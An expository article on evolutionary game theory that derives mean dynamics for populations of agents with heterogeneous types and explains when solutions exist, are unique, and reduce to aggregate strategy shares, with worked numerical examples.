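# Equations for the strategy distribution of large, varied populations of learners, and when they have solutions

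## Populations, types and the question of whether a trajectory exists

Evolutionary game theory is the study of large populations whose members choose among a few strategies, compare payoffs by simple rules and change their choices from time to time. Examples include drivers choosing routes and households deciding whether to get flu shots. A researcher can model such a population by simulating every agent or by writing a differential equation for the distribution of strategies. The equation gives the rate at which the share of the population playing each strategy changes, given the current shares. It is much smaller than the simulation and easier to prove results about, but it is useful only if it has a solution, and preferably only one. This is often easy to check when all agents are alike. When they differ in what they want or how they learn, the equation has to describe what each kind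 of agent is doing, and with infinitely many kinds, the standard theorems on existence and uniqueness have to be applied with care.

### Population games and types

A population game has a continuum of agents with total mass 1, in which each individual agent has zero mass. Each agent plays one strategy from a list, and a strategy's payoff depends on the share of the population playing each strategy. Often the agents meet in random pairs to play a two-player game, and a strategy's payoff is its average over the possible opponents. Payoffs can also depend nonlinearly on the shares, as travel time does on traffic.

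The continuum is a convenient idealisation. One agent switching strategy does not change the shares, so each agent can take them as given when it compares payoffs. The shares can also take any value between 0 and 1, not just multiples of 1/N as in a population of N agents, so it makes sense to differentiate them with respect to time.

A type is a fixed characteristic of an agent, such as its payoff function, learning rule or learning rate. In the model in *Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations* (Zusai, 2019), each agent draws a type at the start and keeps it permanently. This distinguishes types from noise, such as a random shock to an agent's view of the payoffs that is redrawn at every decision. Two agents who receive different shocks can still have the same type, but if one always sees a lower payoff from strategy A than the other does, their types differ.

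There are three ways to record what such a population is doing. The joint strategy distribution gives, for every set of types, the mass of agents in that set who play each strategy. The type-conditional strategy distribution gives, for each type θ, the share x_s(θ) of its agents who play strategy s. The aggregate shares leave types out and give only the fraction of the whole population on each strategy, which is the average over types

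x̄_s = ∫ x_s(θ) μ(dθ),

where μ is the distribution of types. Because types never change, a modeller can compute the joint distribution from the type-conditional one and back again (up to types whose total mass is zero). The aggregate shares contain less. In some games payoffs depend on nothing else, but in others it matters who plays what. In a later version of the paper, Zusai (2021) gives the case of a society spread over many locations, where a type is a place and the weight an agent puts on another group's choices can depend on the distance between them.

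### From individual agents to an equation

In *Part I. Introduction* of their textbook on simulating such populations, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024) define an agent-based model as one that represents individuals and their interactions explicitly. Suppose there are N agents and two strategies, A and B. At random times, each agent looks at the current payoffs and may switch strategies, at a rate set by its revision protocol. The share of agents playing A then moves up and down at random in steps of 1/N.

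With 100 agents, a single switch shifts the share by 0.01. With 10,000 agents, it shifts the share by 0.0001, but switches happen a hundred times as often, and the randomness in who switches when mostly averages out. This leaves the expected net flow, which is the rate at which B-players move to A minus the rate at which A-players move to B. The mean dynamic is the differential equation that sets the rate of change of the shares equal to this flow. *Part V. Agent-based models vs ODE models*, from the same textbook, treats most of the differential equations in evolutionary game theory as mean dynamics of some agent-based model.

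*Excess Payoff Dynamics and Other Well-Behaved Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sandholm, 2005) reports the known result that, over any finite period, a large enough population stays close to the solution of the mean dynamic with high probability. The period must be finite because a finite population that runs for long enough can produce an improbable sequence of switches that no solution follows. The result also assumes that a solution exists.

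### One trajectory, several or none

The equation has the form x′ = V(x), where x is the state of the population and V(x) is the velocity at that state. A trajectory is a path that starts at a given state and whose rate of change at every moment equals the velocity at its current state. Existence means that at least one trajectory leaves each starting state, and uniqueness means that at most one does. Cortés (2009), in *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems*, calls a solution classical if its derivative exists everywhere and is continuous.

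Neither property is guaranteed, even when the state is a single number. Suppose x′ = √x and the state starts at 0. The velocity at 0 is 0, so staying at 0 forever is a trajectory. But x(t) = t²/4 is one too, since its derivative, t/2, is the square root of t²/4. The state can also stay at 0 until any time a and then follow (t − a)²/4. At time 1 it may therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.25, and the modeller has no basis for choosing among these predictions. A simulation can hide this problem. The usual step-by-step method multiplies the velocity by the length of the step, and because the velocity is 0, it never leaves 0 and returns only that solution. If the state starts at 0.0001 instead, there is only one trajectory, which reaches about 0.26 by time 1.

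Now suppose the velocity is −1 when x is at or above 0, and +1 when x is below 0, where x could be the signed distance of some share from a critical value. A trajectory starting at 0 would have to drop below 0 at once, because the velocity there is −1. But the velocity below 0 is +1, so the path would have been rising since it left 0 and would therefore be above 0. This contradiction means that there is no classical solution starting at 0. Cortés works through the mirror image of this equation. Trajectories that start elsewhere exist only until they reach 0. For example, a trajectory starting at 0.3 reaches 0 at time 0.3 and cannot continue.

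Here the modeller has no prediction, although a computer simulation will again produce harmless-looking output, with the state alternating between 0 and one step below it. As the steps get shorter, this output approaches a flat line at 0, which is not a solution, since the equation requires a velocity of −1 there. The common fix is to use a differential inclusion, which allows a set of velocities at a point instead of a single one. If every velocity from −1 to 1 is allowed at 0, the flat line is a solution of the inclusion.

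Both failures occur in ordinary models of behaviour. Suppose that all agents are identical, reconsider at rate 1, and choose the better strategy when they do. Let A be better when more than half the population plays it, and B when less than half does. When the share playing A is exactly 0.5, the agents are indifferent, so the model must allow any split among those who reconsider. The share may rise along 1 − 0.5e^(−t), fall along 0.5e^(−t), or stay where it is; at time 1 these paths are at about 0.82, 0.18 and 0.5. Ely and Sandholm (2004), in *Evolution in Bayesian Games I*, trace this multiplicity to the assumption that everyone has the same preferences. If the agents instead prefer the rarer strategy, and ties go to B, the share's velocity jumps from +0.5 just below one half to −0.5 at one half, and no classical solution starts there.

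### The Lipschitz condition

What went wrong in both equations is that the velocity changed too fast as the state changed. A velocity V is Lipschitz continuous if there is a fixed number L such that

|V(x) − V(y)| ≤ L · |x − y| for all states x and y.

Moving the state by some distance then changes the velocity by at most L times that distance. The velocity 1 − x satisfies this with L = 1. The velocity √x does not, because near 0 the ratio of the change in velocity to the distance grows without limit. It is ten between 0 and 0.01 and a hundred between 0 and 0.0001, so no single L works. A velocity that jumps also fails, because it changes by a fixed amount over arbitrarily small distances.

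By the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, if the velocity is Lipschitz continuous, exactly one trajectory leaves each starting point, at least for a short time. If the same Lipschitz constant L works for all states, the trajectory continues forever. (With only a local L, it may run off to infinity in finite time, as the solution 1/(1 − t) of x′ = x² does at time 1.) The proof starts with a guessed path, computes the velocities along it, and adds them up over time to get a new path, then repeats these steps. For x′ = 1 − x starting from 0, the constant guess x = 0 gives t, then t − t²/2, then t − t²/2 + t³/6, and the sequence converges to 1 − e^(−t). Over a time interval of length h, each round multiplies the gap between any two guesses by at most L·h. When h is smaller than 1/L, repeated rounds therefore bring all guesses to the same path, which is the only solution. Repeating the argument from the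 end of the interval extends the trajectory.

Two trajectories that start a distance d apart are also at most d·e^(Lt) apart at time t, so with L = 2 an error of 0.01 in the starting share grows to no more than 0.074 by time 1. Sandholm includes this continuous dependence on the starting state, along with existence and uniqueness, among his requirements for a well-behaved dynamic, because without them small errors about present behaviour can lead to large errors in predicting the near future.

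The Lipschitz condition is sufficient for a unique solution, but not necessary. Cortés gives the example of the velocity −x log x, which violates the condition at 0 but still has a single solution from every start. When the state consists of finitely many numbers, a theorem of Peano guarantees that a solution exists as long as the velocity is continuous. The solution may not be unique, as with x′ = √x starting from 0. In infinitely many dimensions, continuity no longer guarantees that a solution exists. The Picard–Lindelöf argument, which uses the Lipschitz condition, still works there if the distance between states is defined so that the resulting space has no gaps. The Lipschitz condition is therefore the natural one to aim for when agents come in infinitely many types.

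### The threshold example

A small game in which agents choose between A and B shows how such a state arises. An agent of type θ gets x̄ − θ from A, where x̄ is the share of the whole population playing A, and 0 from B. Its threshold is therefore θ, and it prefers A when x̄ is above θ and B when x̄ is below θ. The types are spread uniformly over the interval from 0.2 to 0.8. For example, A could be joining a messaging service that becomes more useful as others join, with θ as the bother of signing up. Random pairwise meetings give the same payoffs on average if an A-player earns 1 − θ against another A-player and −θ against a B-player.

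When x̄ is between 0.2 and 0.8, the fraction of agents who prefer A is (x̄ − 0.2)/0.6, which is a quarter at x̄ = 0.35, half at 0.5 and two thirds at 0.6. Below 0.2 nobody prefers A, and above 0.8 everybody does. All agents can already be playing what they prefer only when x̄ is 0, 0.5 or 1.

The average x̄ describes the population completely only if every agent has the same threshold. Suppose thresholds differ and x̄ = 0.5. If half the agents of every type play A, then half the population would gain by switching, namely the B-players with thresholds below 0.5 and the A-players with thresholds above it. If the types below 0.5 all play A and the rest play B, nobody would gain. If the types below 0.5 all play B and the rest play A, everybody would. To distinguish these populations, we need to know x(θ), the share of A-players among agents of type θ, for every θ from 0.2 to 0.8, so the state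 is now a function instead of a single number.

The equation likewise becomes a family of equations, one for the velocity of each x(θ). If the future path of x̄ were known, each type's equation could be treated separately, with the single number x(θ) as its only unknown. But x̄ is the average of all the x(θ), so the paths of all types must be found together.

A modeller could describe the population with finitely many numbers by sorting the agents into six equal groups with thresholds 0.25, 0.35, ..., 0.75. But then a sixth of the population changes its preference at once when x̄ passes 0.35, whereas under the uniform distribution a rise of 0.01 in x̄ changes the preference of one agent in sixty. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2026), in *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators*, work with finitely many types. Their conformists follow the rule of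 the threshold example, playing A once its share reaches their own threshold, while nonconformists avoid the common strategy and imitators copy the highest earners. The continuous-time limit they obtain is a differential inclusion. For populations of only conformists and nonconformists, *From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics* (2023) contains a shortcut, called the "abstract state", that tracks only the share of A-players.

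### From identical agents to a continuum of types

The early models did not need a function as their state, because their agents were identical. Gilboa and Matsui introduced the best response dynamic for such a population in 1991. In 1995 Hofbauer found a game in which its solutions repeatedly leave an equilibrium and return to it, which is possible only because solutions are not unique. Researchers who wanted agents to differ mostly divided the population into finitely many groups. Those who allowed a continuous range of preferences found ways to keep the state small. Blonski (1999) assumed that changes in the aggregate shares depend only on the shares themselves, and Ellison and Fudenberg (2000) had agents respond to the average of all past play, which could then serve as the state. Ely and Sandholm (2005) took the function from preferences to behaviour as the state and proved that solutions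 exist and are unique when agents switch to best responses. In their model, too, changes in the aggregate shares turn out to depend only on the shares. Zusai objects that this is virtually the same as having one representative agent, since the distribution of choices across types cannot then affect how the shares change. Zusai's own framework, which first circulated in 2018 and was published in a journal in 2023, drops this restriction and lets agents differ in their revision protocols as well as their payoffs. Much of its mathematics comes from Oechssler and Riedel's work on a different infinite-dimensional problem, in which identical agents have a continuum of strategies.

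## Deriving the equation from the agents' switching rules

As in a uniform population, agents in a varied population switch strategies one at a time, and the mean dynamic comes from counting arrivals and departures at each strategy. These must be counted separately for each type, because agents of different types can face different payoffs or respond to them differently.

### Flows within a type

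Suppose every agent has a random alarm clock and can switch strategies only when it rings. The usual choice is a Poisson clock, whose chance of ringing in the next moment does not depend on when it last rang. When the clock rings, the agent compares the current payoffs and decides whether to switch.

The revision protocol gives the rate ρ_sr(π) at which an agent switches from strategy s to strategy r when its payoffs are π, a list with one number per strategy. This rate is how often the agent's clock rings times the probability that a ring leads to that switch. A rate of 0.3 could come from a clock that rings once per unit of time, with a switch on 30% of rings, or from one that rings ten times as often, with a switch on 3% of them. Both give the same expected flow and therefore the same equation.

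In a short time dt, an agent playing r switches to s with a probability of about ρ_rs dt. Among agents of type θ, a share x_r(θ) plays r. Adding up the arrivals at s and subtracting the departures gives the mean dynamic for that type,

x_s′(θ) = ∑_r x_r(θ) ρ_rs(π(θ)) − x_s(θ) ∑_r ρ_sr(π(θ)),

where the prime denotes the rate of change and π(θ) lists the payoffs of type θ in the current state. With only A and B, and x(θ) for the share playing A, this becomes

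x′(θ) = (1 − x(θ)) ρ_BA − x(θ) ρ_AB.

In the threshold example, suppose that at some moment 60% of type θ = 0.3 and 60% of the whole population play A. An agent of this type gets 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 from A and 0 from B. If agents switch to a better strategy at a rate equal to the gain, the 40% of this type playing B move to A at rate 0.3 and none move back, so the share of this type playing A rises at 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 per unit of time.

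The equation keeps each type's shares between 0 and 1, with a sum of 1. The sum stays constant because every agent who leaves one strategy joins another, so the velocities add up to zero. No share can fall below 0 because once nobody of a type plays a strategy, no agent of that type can leave it.

Simulations often run in discrete ticks instead, and each agent revises with a fixed probability per tick. *Part V. Agent-based models vs ODE models* defines one unit of time as the number of ticks in which an agent revises once on average, which is 100 ticks if the probability is 0.01. The mean dynamic is a good approximation only if this probability is low, because agents who revise in the same tick all react to the same state. If all agents revised in every tick and chose their better strategy, the share playing A in the threshold example would jump from 60% to two thirds in one tick.

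### The joint distribution and its density

The type-conditional distribution x(θ) is the natural place to write the switching rule, since an agent responds to its own payoffs. Adding up its shares over a set of types T gives the joint strategy distribution:

X_s(T) = ∫_T x_s(θ) μ(dθ).

In the threshold example, the types from 0.2 to 0.5 make up half the population. If 60% of the agents of each of these types play A, then X_A of this set is 0.3.

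Going back from X to x takes more care. With finitely many types, the modeller can divide the mass of A-players of a type by the mass of that type. This fails with a continuum of types, because each type has mass zero and the division is 0/0. But a short interval of types still has positive mass. For example, if the types from 0.27 to 0.33 make up a tenth of the population and a mass of 0.06 among them plays A, the average share of A-players in that interval is 0.6. Shrinking the interval around 0.3 should give the share for type 0.3.

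The Radon–Nikodym theorem guarantees that a function x_s with the right integrals exists, provided that X_s puts no mass on any set of types whose own mass is zero. Zusai gets this condition from the fact that no strategy can hold more agents of some types than there are, so X_s(T) ≤ μ(T) for every T. A lump of A-players at exactly θ = 0.3, which no share between 0 and 1 could represent, is therefore impossible. The theorem also makes x_s unique, except on sets of types with total mass zero. (There is no such ready-made bound when the continuum consists of strategies, because the whole population can gather on one of them.)

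The equation for the joint distribution follows by integrating the velocities:

X_s′(T) = ∫_T x_s′(θ) μ(dθ).

Suppose again that 60% of every type play A and that agents switch at a rate equal to their gain. The types from 0.2 to 0.4 are a third of the population and gain 0.3 on average by switching to A, so the mass of A-players among them grows at 0.4 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.04. Types below 0.6 together add A-players at a rate of about 0.053, and types above 0.6 lose them at 0.02. The aggregate share of A therefore rises at about 0.033, compared with 0.12 within type 0.3.

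### The main protocols

The table lists the common protocols and the velocity of A's share that each produces for type 0.3 in the same state. The notation [z]₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and π̄ is the average payoff among agents of the type, here 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

| Protocol | Rate of switching from s to r | B to A | A to B | Velocity of A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith (pairwise comparison) | [π_r − π_s]₊ | 0.3 | 0 | 0.12 |
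| Logit, noise η = 0.1 | exp(π_r/η) / ∑_k exp(π_k/η) | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.353 |
| Best response | 1 if r is the unique best strategy, 0 if r is not optimal | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Tempered best response, Q(q) = 1 − exp(−q/0.3) | Q(π_r − π_s) if r is the unique best strategy, 0 if r is not optimal | 0.632 | 0 | 0.253 |
| Imitation within the type | x_r(θ) [π_r − π_s]₊ | 0.18 | 0 | 0.072 |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash | [π_r − π̄]₊ | 0.12 | 0 | 0.048 |

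Some of the velocities depend on the units of payoff, so they can't be used to rank how quickly people learn. Doubling all payoffs doubles the Smith velocity to 0.24 but leaves the best response velocity at 0.4.

A logit agent revises at rate 1. At each revision it adds an independent random shock to each payoff, drawn from a double exponential distribution, and picks the strategy with the highest total. With noise 0.1 it chooses A 95% of the time. With noise 1 it chooses A only 57% of the time, and since 60% of the type already play A, A's share falls at a rate of about 0.026 even though A has the higher payoff. Sandholm considers this a defect of noisy best responses in general, because shares can shift toward strategies with lower payoffs and the population can settle at a state that is not a Nash equilibrium (a state in which nobody would gain by switching).

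Exact best response has no such noise, but its velocity jumps. If 60% of type 0.3 play A, the velocity for this type changes from 0.4 to −0.6 when the aggregate share drops from just above 0.3 to just below it. Tempering makes the switching rate depend on the size of the gain q, through a function Q that is zero when the gain is zero. In Zusai's interpretation, a revising agent draws a random switching cost and moves only if the gain exceeds it, so Q(q) is the probability that the cost is below q. The entry in the table assumes exponentially distributed costs with mean 0.3. Tempering removes the jump when there are two strategies, but may not when there are three. For example, an agent playing C who would gain 0.2 from switching to either A or B still changes its target abruptly when A overtakes B.

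Under imitation, an agent samples another agent and copies its strategy at a rate proportional to the gain. Substituting this protocol into the mean dynamic gives

x_s′(θ) = x_s(θ) (π_s(θ) − π̄(θ)),

which is the replicator dynamic, the best-known equation in the field. A strategy grows in proportion to its current share and to its advantage over the average, here 0.6 × (0.3 − 0.18) = 0.072. A strategy that nobody plays stays unused, because there is nobody to copy.

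Different switching rules can produce the same equation. Suppose agents copy the strategy they sample at a rate of 1 minus their own current payoff, whatever the sampled strategy's payoff, so agents with lower payoffs switch more often. Arrivals at A are then 0.4 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.24 and departures are 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.168. Far more agents switch in both directions than before, but the net flow into A is again 0.072, so observing the shares alone would not be enough to distinguish the two protocols.

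Under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash protocol, which goes back to a 1950 paper on zero-sum games, agents compare each strategy's payoff with the average payoff instead of with their own, so they can adopt strategies that no one is using. Sandholm explains why the revision rate has to vary. If agents revised at a fixed rate and chose among the above-average strategies in proportion to their excess payoffs, then with two strategies they would always choose the better one, and the velocity would be discontinuous, as in the best response dynamic. Under the actual protocol, revisions become rare as the possible gains shrink, which makes the velocity Lipschitz continuous.

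### Lasting differences and passing shocks

Individual agents behave differently under fixed types than under passing shocks, like those behind the logit rule. If agents in the threshold example drew a new threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 at every revision, each revising agent would choose A with probability two thirds when 60% of the population play A, and over time all agents would behave alike. If thresholds are fixed and agents always choose the better strategy, an agent with threshold 0.3 picks A at every revision in this state, and an agent with threshold 0.7 picks B.

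Under best responses, the aggregate share rises at the same rate, 0.067, in both populations, and Ely and Sandholm proved that this equality holds in general. The populations differ in who plays A. An observer who knows an agent's last choice can predict its next one better if thresholds are fixed, and econometricians would include a fixed effect for that agent. The logit agents in the table combine both kinds of variation, with a permanent threshold of 0.3 and new shocks at each revision.

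Agents can differ lastingly in their attitudes to risk even when their payoffs are the same. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, study agents who share one payoff matrix but have different, fixed attitudes to risk. In their example, A yields 4 against an A-player and 0 against a B-player, while B yields 3 and 2. A risk-neutral agent prefers A once more than two thirds of the population play it. This threshold is 2% for their risk-seeking agents and 88% for their risk-averse agents. If risk-seeking agents make up 30% of the population, they can settle on A while the rest settle on B, and nobody wants to switch, even though everyone would be better off if all played A.

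### Types that follow different protocols

Types can also differ in how they respond to payoffs. The derivation stays the same, except that the rates ρ_sr depend on the type. If agents of one type revise twice as often as those of another, for example, all their rates are twice as large, and so is the velocity for their type.

Two groups with the same payoffs but different switching rules have to count as separate types. Suppose that half the agents with threshold 0.3 follow the Smith protocol and the other half play best responses, and that 60% of each group play A. If the aggregate share playing A stayed at 0.6, then after half a unit of time about 66% of the Smith agents and 76% of the best responders would play A. The average share across the two groups would then no longer determine how fast that average changes.

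This differs from a population in which every agent mixes protocols. Sandholm describes agents with two clocks, one that usually leads to imitation and a slower one that leads them to evaluate strategies directly. Jeng and Martins (2026), in *Learning in Large Populations With Anticipatory Payoffs*, call such mixtures hybrid rules. One of their examples adds 1% of the Smith rate to the imitation rate. For type 0.3 the velocity barely changes, from 0.072 to 0.0732, but agents will now discover a good strategy that nobody plays. Since all agents mix in the same way, the mixture is a single protocol and needs no extra types.

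### Whom the agents imitate

When agents differ in type, an imitation rule must specify whose behaviour they observe. Zusai mainly assumes that agents observe others of their own type, as in the table. Agents could instead sample from the whole population and judge the sampled strategy by their own payoffs, which replaces x_r(θ) in the protocol with the aggregate share x̄_r. If nobody of type 0.3 plays A but 60% of the population does, agents of that type keep playing B under within-type imitation but switch to A at rate 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 under population-wide imitation.

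Sampling from everyone can also reduce the share of a type playing the strategy it prefers. Suppose 90% of type 0.3 play A, the aggregate share is still 60%, and agents copy at a rate of 1 minus their own payoff. Arrivals at A are 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.06 and departures are 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.252, so the share playing A falls at a rate of 0.192, even though A is better for every agent of this type. If agents copy only better strategies, the share instead rises at a rate of 0.018. The two forms of imitation gave the same equation when agents sampled only their own type, but here they move the share in opposite directions. Zusai therefore keeps the result that solutions exist under population-wide observation, but warns that the usual link between payoffs and growth may fail.

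Agents might not know their own payoffs well enough to judge what they see. In Aghaeeyan and Ramazi's *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics* (2026), agents copy whoever earns most in the whole population, even if the earner is of another type. In the threshold example, when 60% play A, an A-player with threshold 0.25 earns 0.35 and every B-player earns 0. All revising agents therefore choose A, including those with threshold 0.7, who would get −0.1 from A and 0 from B. When 30% play A, revising agents still choose A if some A-players have thresholds below 0.3, because the highest earner is then an A-player. If all A-players have thresholds above 0.3, they earn less than 0 and revising agents choose B. The velocity jumps between these cases, so the mean dynamic is a differential inclusion.

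### Payoffs that depend on who plays what

So far, payoffs have depended only on how many agents play A. In Zusai's model of random matching, an agent's payoff can also depend on the type of its opponent. If u_sr(θ, θ′) is what type θ gets from playing s against an opponent of type θ′ who plays r, its expected payoff is

F_s(θ) = ∫ ∑_r u_sr(θ, θ′) x_r(θ′) μ(dθ′).

An agent cannot see its opponent's type, so it has to use the same strategy against everyone. Types are permanent, but Zusai also lets agents receive a new, noisy signal at each match. A strategy then assigns an action to each signal, so with two signals and two actions there are four strategies.

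In a structured population, such as the society spread over many locations, a weight g(θ, θ′) measures how much group θ′ matters to group θ. Suppose that users of the messaging service in the threshold example care only about contacts on their own side of the threshold 0.5. Suppose also that everyone below 0.5 and 20% of those above it play A, so the aggregate share is still 60%. An agent with threshold 0.55 would get 0.6 − 0.55 = 0.05 from A if it cared about everyone. Because it cares only about its own side, it gets 0.2 − 0.55 = −0.35 and prefers B. Weights can also be negative, for agents who want to do the opposite of what another group does. The formula for the flows stays the same in all these games, because the structure enters only through the payoffs π(θ).

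*Multi-type random game dynamics* (2026) has a similar set-up with finitely many types, where an agent's payoff depends separately on the behaviour of its own type and of each other type.

### What recent models still assume

Independent clocks and short-sighted agents are still standard. In *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* (2026), players revise whole policies, which specify an action for each state of a changing environment, but they still revise at the times set by independent Poisson clocks with the same rate. Agents also usually share one protocol. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi note that most studies of long-run behaviour give all agents the same decision rule, though their own population mixes conformists, nonconformists and imitators. Mohammadi and colleagues let attitudes to risk vary but give every agent the same protocol.

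Jeng and Martins let payoffs depend on past as well as current shares, like a road toll that rises when congestion is growing, but their agents respond only to current payoffs and shares. Agents who store values or beliefs need a larger state. Jeng and Martins consider it unrealistic for a population to stick to one kind of rule, so they use hybrid rules. But all agents share the same hybrid rule and face the same payoffs, so they are indistinguishable, and the aggregate shares describe the whole population. The paper also assumes that switching rates are Lipschitz continuous, mainly for simplicity, since such rates can approximate best responses as closely as desired.

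## Deciding whether the overall strategy shares are enough

If the only question is how many people will join the messaging service, an equation for the aggregate shares alone would be much easier to solve than one that tracks the share of A-players at every threshold. Such an equation exists only if the aggregate shares determine their own rate of change, regardless of which types play which strategy. A dynamic with this property is called aggregable.

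### A test that compares velocities

Write the full dynamic as x′ = V(x), where V(x)(θ) is the velocity for type θ, and the candidate for the reduced equation as x̄′ = G(x̄). Ely and Sandholm prove that, when V and G are Lipschitz continuous, the aggregate shares of every solution of the full equation solve the reduced one if and only if

∫ V(x)(θ) μ(dθ) = G(x̄) for every state x.

The left side is the average velocity over types, so a modeller can check the condition without solving either equation.

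Averaging over types is linear, and the aggregate shares of two populations are never further apart than the populations themselves. The rate of change of the average is therefore the average of the rates of change, so x̄ changes at the rate on the left side of the condition. If the condition holds, this rate is G(x̄), so x̄ solves the reduced equation. Conversely, if the aggregate shares of every solution solve the reduced equation, then the average rate of change at time 0 must equal G(x̄) at the starting state. Any state can be the starting state, so the condition holds at every state.

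For best responders who revise at rate 1, the velocity for type θ is b(θ, x̄) − x(θ), where b(θ, x̄) is 1 if the type prefers A and 0 if it prefers B. The first term depends on the state only through x̄, and the second averages to x̄. The dynamic is therefore aggregable, provided that thresholds are spread out enough for V to be Lipschitz continuous. In the threshold example, for x̄ between 0.2 and 0.8, the reduced equation is

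x̄′ = (x̄ − 0.2)/0.6 − x̄ = (2/3)(x̄ − 0.5).

The share of A-players starts at 0.6 and grows as 0.5 + 0.1e^(2t/3) until it reaches 0.8 at about time 1.65. After that, everybody prefers A, and the share of B-players shrinks in proportion to e^(−t).

The same argument works whenever every type moves at rate 1 toward a target that depends only on x̄, as logit agents with permanent thresholds do. With noise 0.1 and 60% of the population playing A, that share rises at a rate of about 0.049, regardless of which types play A.

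### Stable equilibria in the full and reduced equations

In equilibrium every type plays its best response to x̄, so the aggregate shares determine the whole state. Ely and Sandholm prove that an equilibrium is stable under the full best response dynamic exactly when its aggregate shares are stable under the reduced one. They prove this for Lyapunov stability (trajectories that start close enough stay close), asymptotic stability (they also converge to the equilibrium), and global asymptotic stability (trajectories converge from every start). In the threshold example, x̄ moves away from 0.5 and toward 0 or 1. In the full model, therefore, the equilibrium in which the types below 0.5 play A and the rest play B is unstable, and the two equilibria in which everybody plays the same strategy are asymptotically stable.

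This needs proof because, outside equilibrium, many full states share the same aggregate. For example, when the half of the population with thresholds above 0.5 plays A, everybody wants to switch, but the reduced equation is at rest. In the full model, 63% of each type have switched after one unit of time, with equal flows in both directions. Because the population can change this much while its average stays constant, it is not obvious that stability of the average implies anything about the full state.

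To go from the reduced equation to the full one, suppose x̄ stays near its equilibrium value. Few agents then have a best response that differs from their equilibrium strategy, so the population always moves toward a target near the equilibrium. If it starts near the equilibrium, it stays near it. To show that it also converges, Ely and Sandholm compare it with a nearby population whose aggregate shares are exactly at equilibrium. Best responses in the second population never change, so it moves in a straight line to the equilibrium. The first population stays close to the second because solutions depend continuously on their starting states.

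For the other direction, any aggregate shares near equilibrium must match those of some full state that is equally near the full equilibrium. Such a state is hard to find because no type's share can go below 0 or above 1, but the paper constructs one in every case.

*Evolution in Bayesian games II* (Sandholm, 2007) applies these results to mixed equilibria, in which identical agents randomise. Harsanyi had earlier reinterpreted these as equilibria among slightly different agents who each have a definite preference, and the results can be used to study whether a population would learn to play them.

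### When agents with more to gain switch sooner

The table compares three populations in the threshold example under the Smith protocol (where the switching rate equals the gain) and under best responses. In all three, 60% play A.

| Who plays A | B-players who would gain from A | A-players who would gain from B | Growth of A's share, Smith | Growth of A's share, best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
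| 60% of every type | 26.7% of the population, by 0.20 on average | 20%, by 0.10 | 0.0333 | 0.0667 |
| Lowest thresholds (below 0.56) | 6.7%, by 0.02 | none | 0.0013 | 0.0667 |
| Highest thresholds (above 0.44) | 40%, by 0.28 | 33.3%, by 0.10 | 0.0787 | 0.0667 |

In every row, the B-players who want to switch outnumber the A-players who do by 6.7% of the population, because two thirds prefer A and 60% play it. Best responders all switch at the same rate, so this difference alone determines how A's overall share changes. Under the Smith protocol, however, each group's size is multiplied by its average gain, which depends on who plays what.

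Even the direction of change can differ. Suppose the agents with thresholds between 0.48 and 0.72 play B and everyone else plays A, so that 60% still play A. The B-players who want to switch are closer to indifferent than the A-players who want to switch. A's share falls at a rate of 0.009 under the Smith protocol, but rises at 0.0667 under best responses, as before.

With two strategies, and switching rates that depend only on an agent's type and x̄, averaging the mean dynamic over types gives

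x̄′ = ∫ ρ_BA(θ) μ(dθ) − ∫ [ρ_BA(θ) + ρ_AB(θ)] x(θ) μ(dθ).

The first term depends only on x̄. The second weights each type's A-players by the sum of that type's two switching rates. If the sum is the same for all types, the second term is that sum times x̄, and the dynamic is aggregable. If the sum varies, moving A-players from types with a low sum to types with a high one changes x̄′ without changing x̄. Such a move is impossible only when everybody plays the same strategy. The sum is always 1 for best responders and logit agents, but it is |x̄ − θ| under the Smith protocol.

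In *Nonaggregable evolutionary dynamics under payoff heterogeneity*, Zusai (2017) proves a version of this for any number of strategies. Aggregation generically fails because it works only if certain sums of switching rates happen to be equal across types. These sums usually differ if agents with more to gain switch faster, as they do under the Smith, tempered best response, imitation and Brown–von Neumann–Nash protocols.

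One of Zusai's simulations has 20,000 agents of two equally common types and three strategies. Almost all agents of one type start on B, and almost all of the other start on C. Switching to A would raise the first type's payoff by about 0.4 and the second's by about 0.1. Under best responses, the two groups leave their starting strategies at the same rate. Under the Smith protocol, the first group initially leaves about four times as fast, so the aggregate path bends toward C. The starting shares alone, which are equal for B and C, give no reason to expect this bend.

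### Ending up at a different equilibrium

Who plays what can also change the long-run outcome. In another of Zusai's examples, agents choose whether to participate in an activity. The payoff from participating is (49x̄ − 1)/20, where x̄ is the share of participants. The payoff from staying out is θ, which varies across agents from 0 to 3, and the fraction of agents with θ below z is √(z + 1) − 1. Under best responses, participation shares of 0 and 0.25 are stable and a share of 0.2 is unstable.

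Suppose that only the quarter of the population with the best outside options participates. If agents best respond, participation stays at exactly 0.25 as these agents leave and those who should participate join. If agents instead switch at a rate equal to the cube of their gain, those who should leave gain at least 1.5 and leave at a rate of at least 3.4, while those who should join gain at most 0.56 and join at a rate of at most 0.18. Most participants leave before their replacements join, and participation is at most about 2% by time 1 and then goes to 0.

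This does not make the equilibrium at 0.25 unstable under the cubic rule. Zusai proves that a wide class of dynamics have the same locally stable equilibria in potential games, where a single function generates all the payoffs. The participation game is a potential game. But in the full model, a population is near equilibrium only if most agents already play their equilibrium strategies. In this example, half the agents don't, even though the aggregate share is exactly at its equilibrium value.

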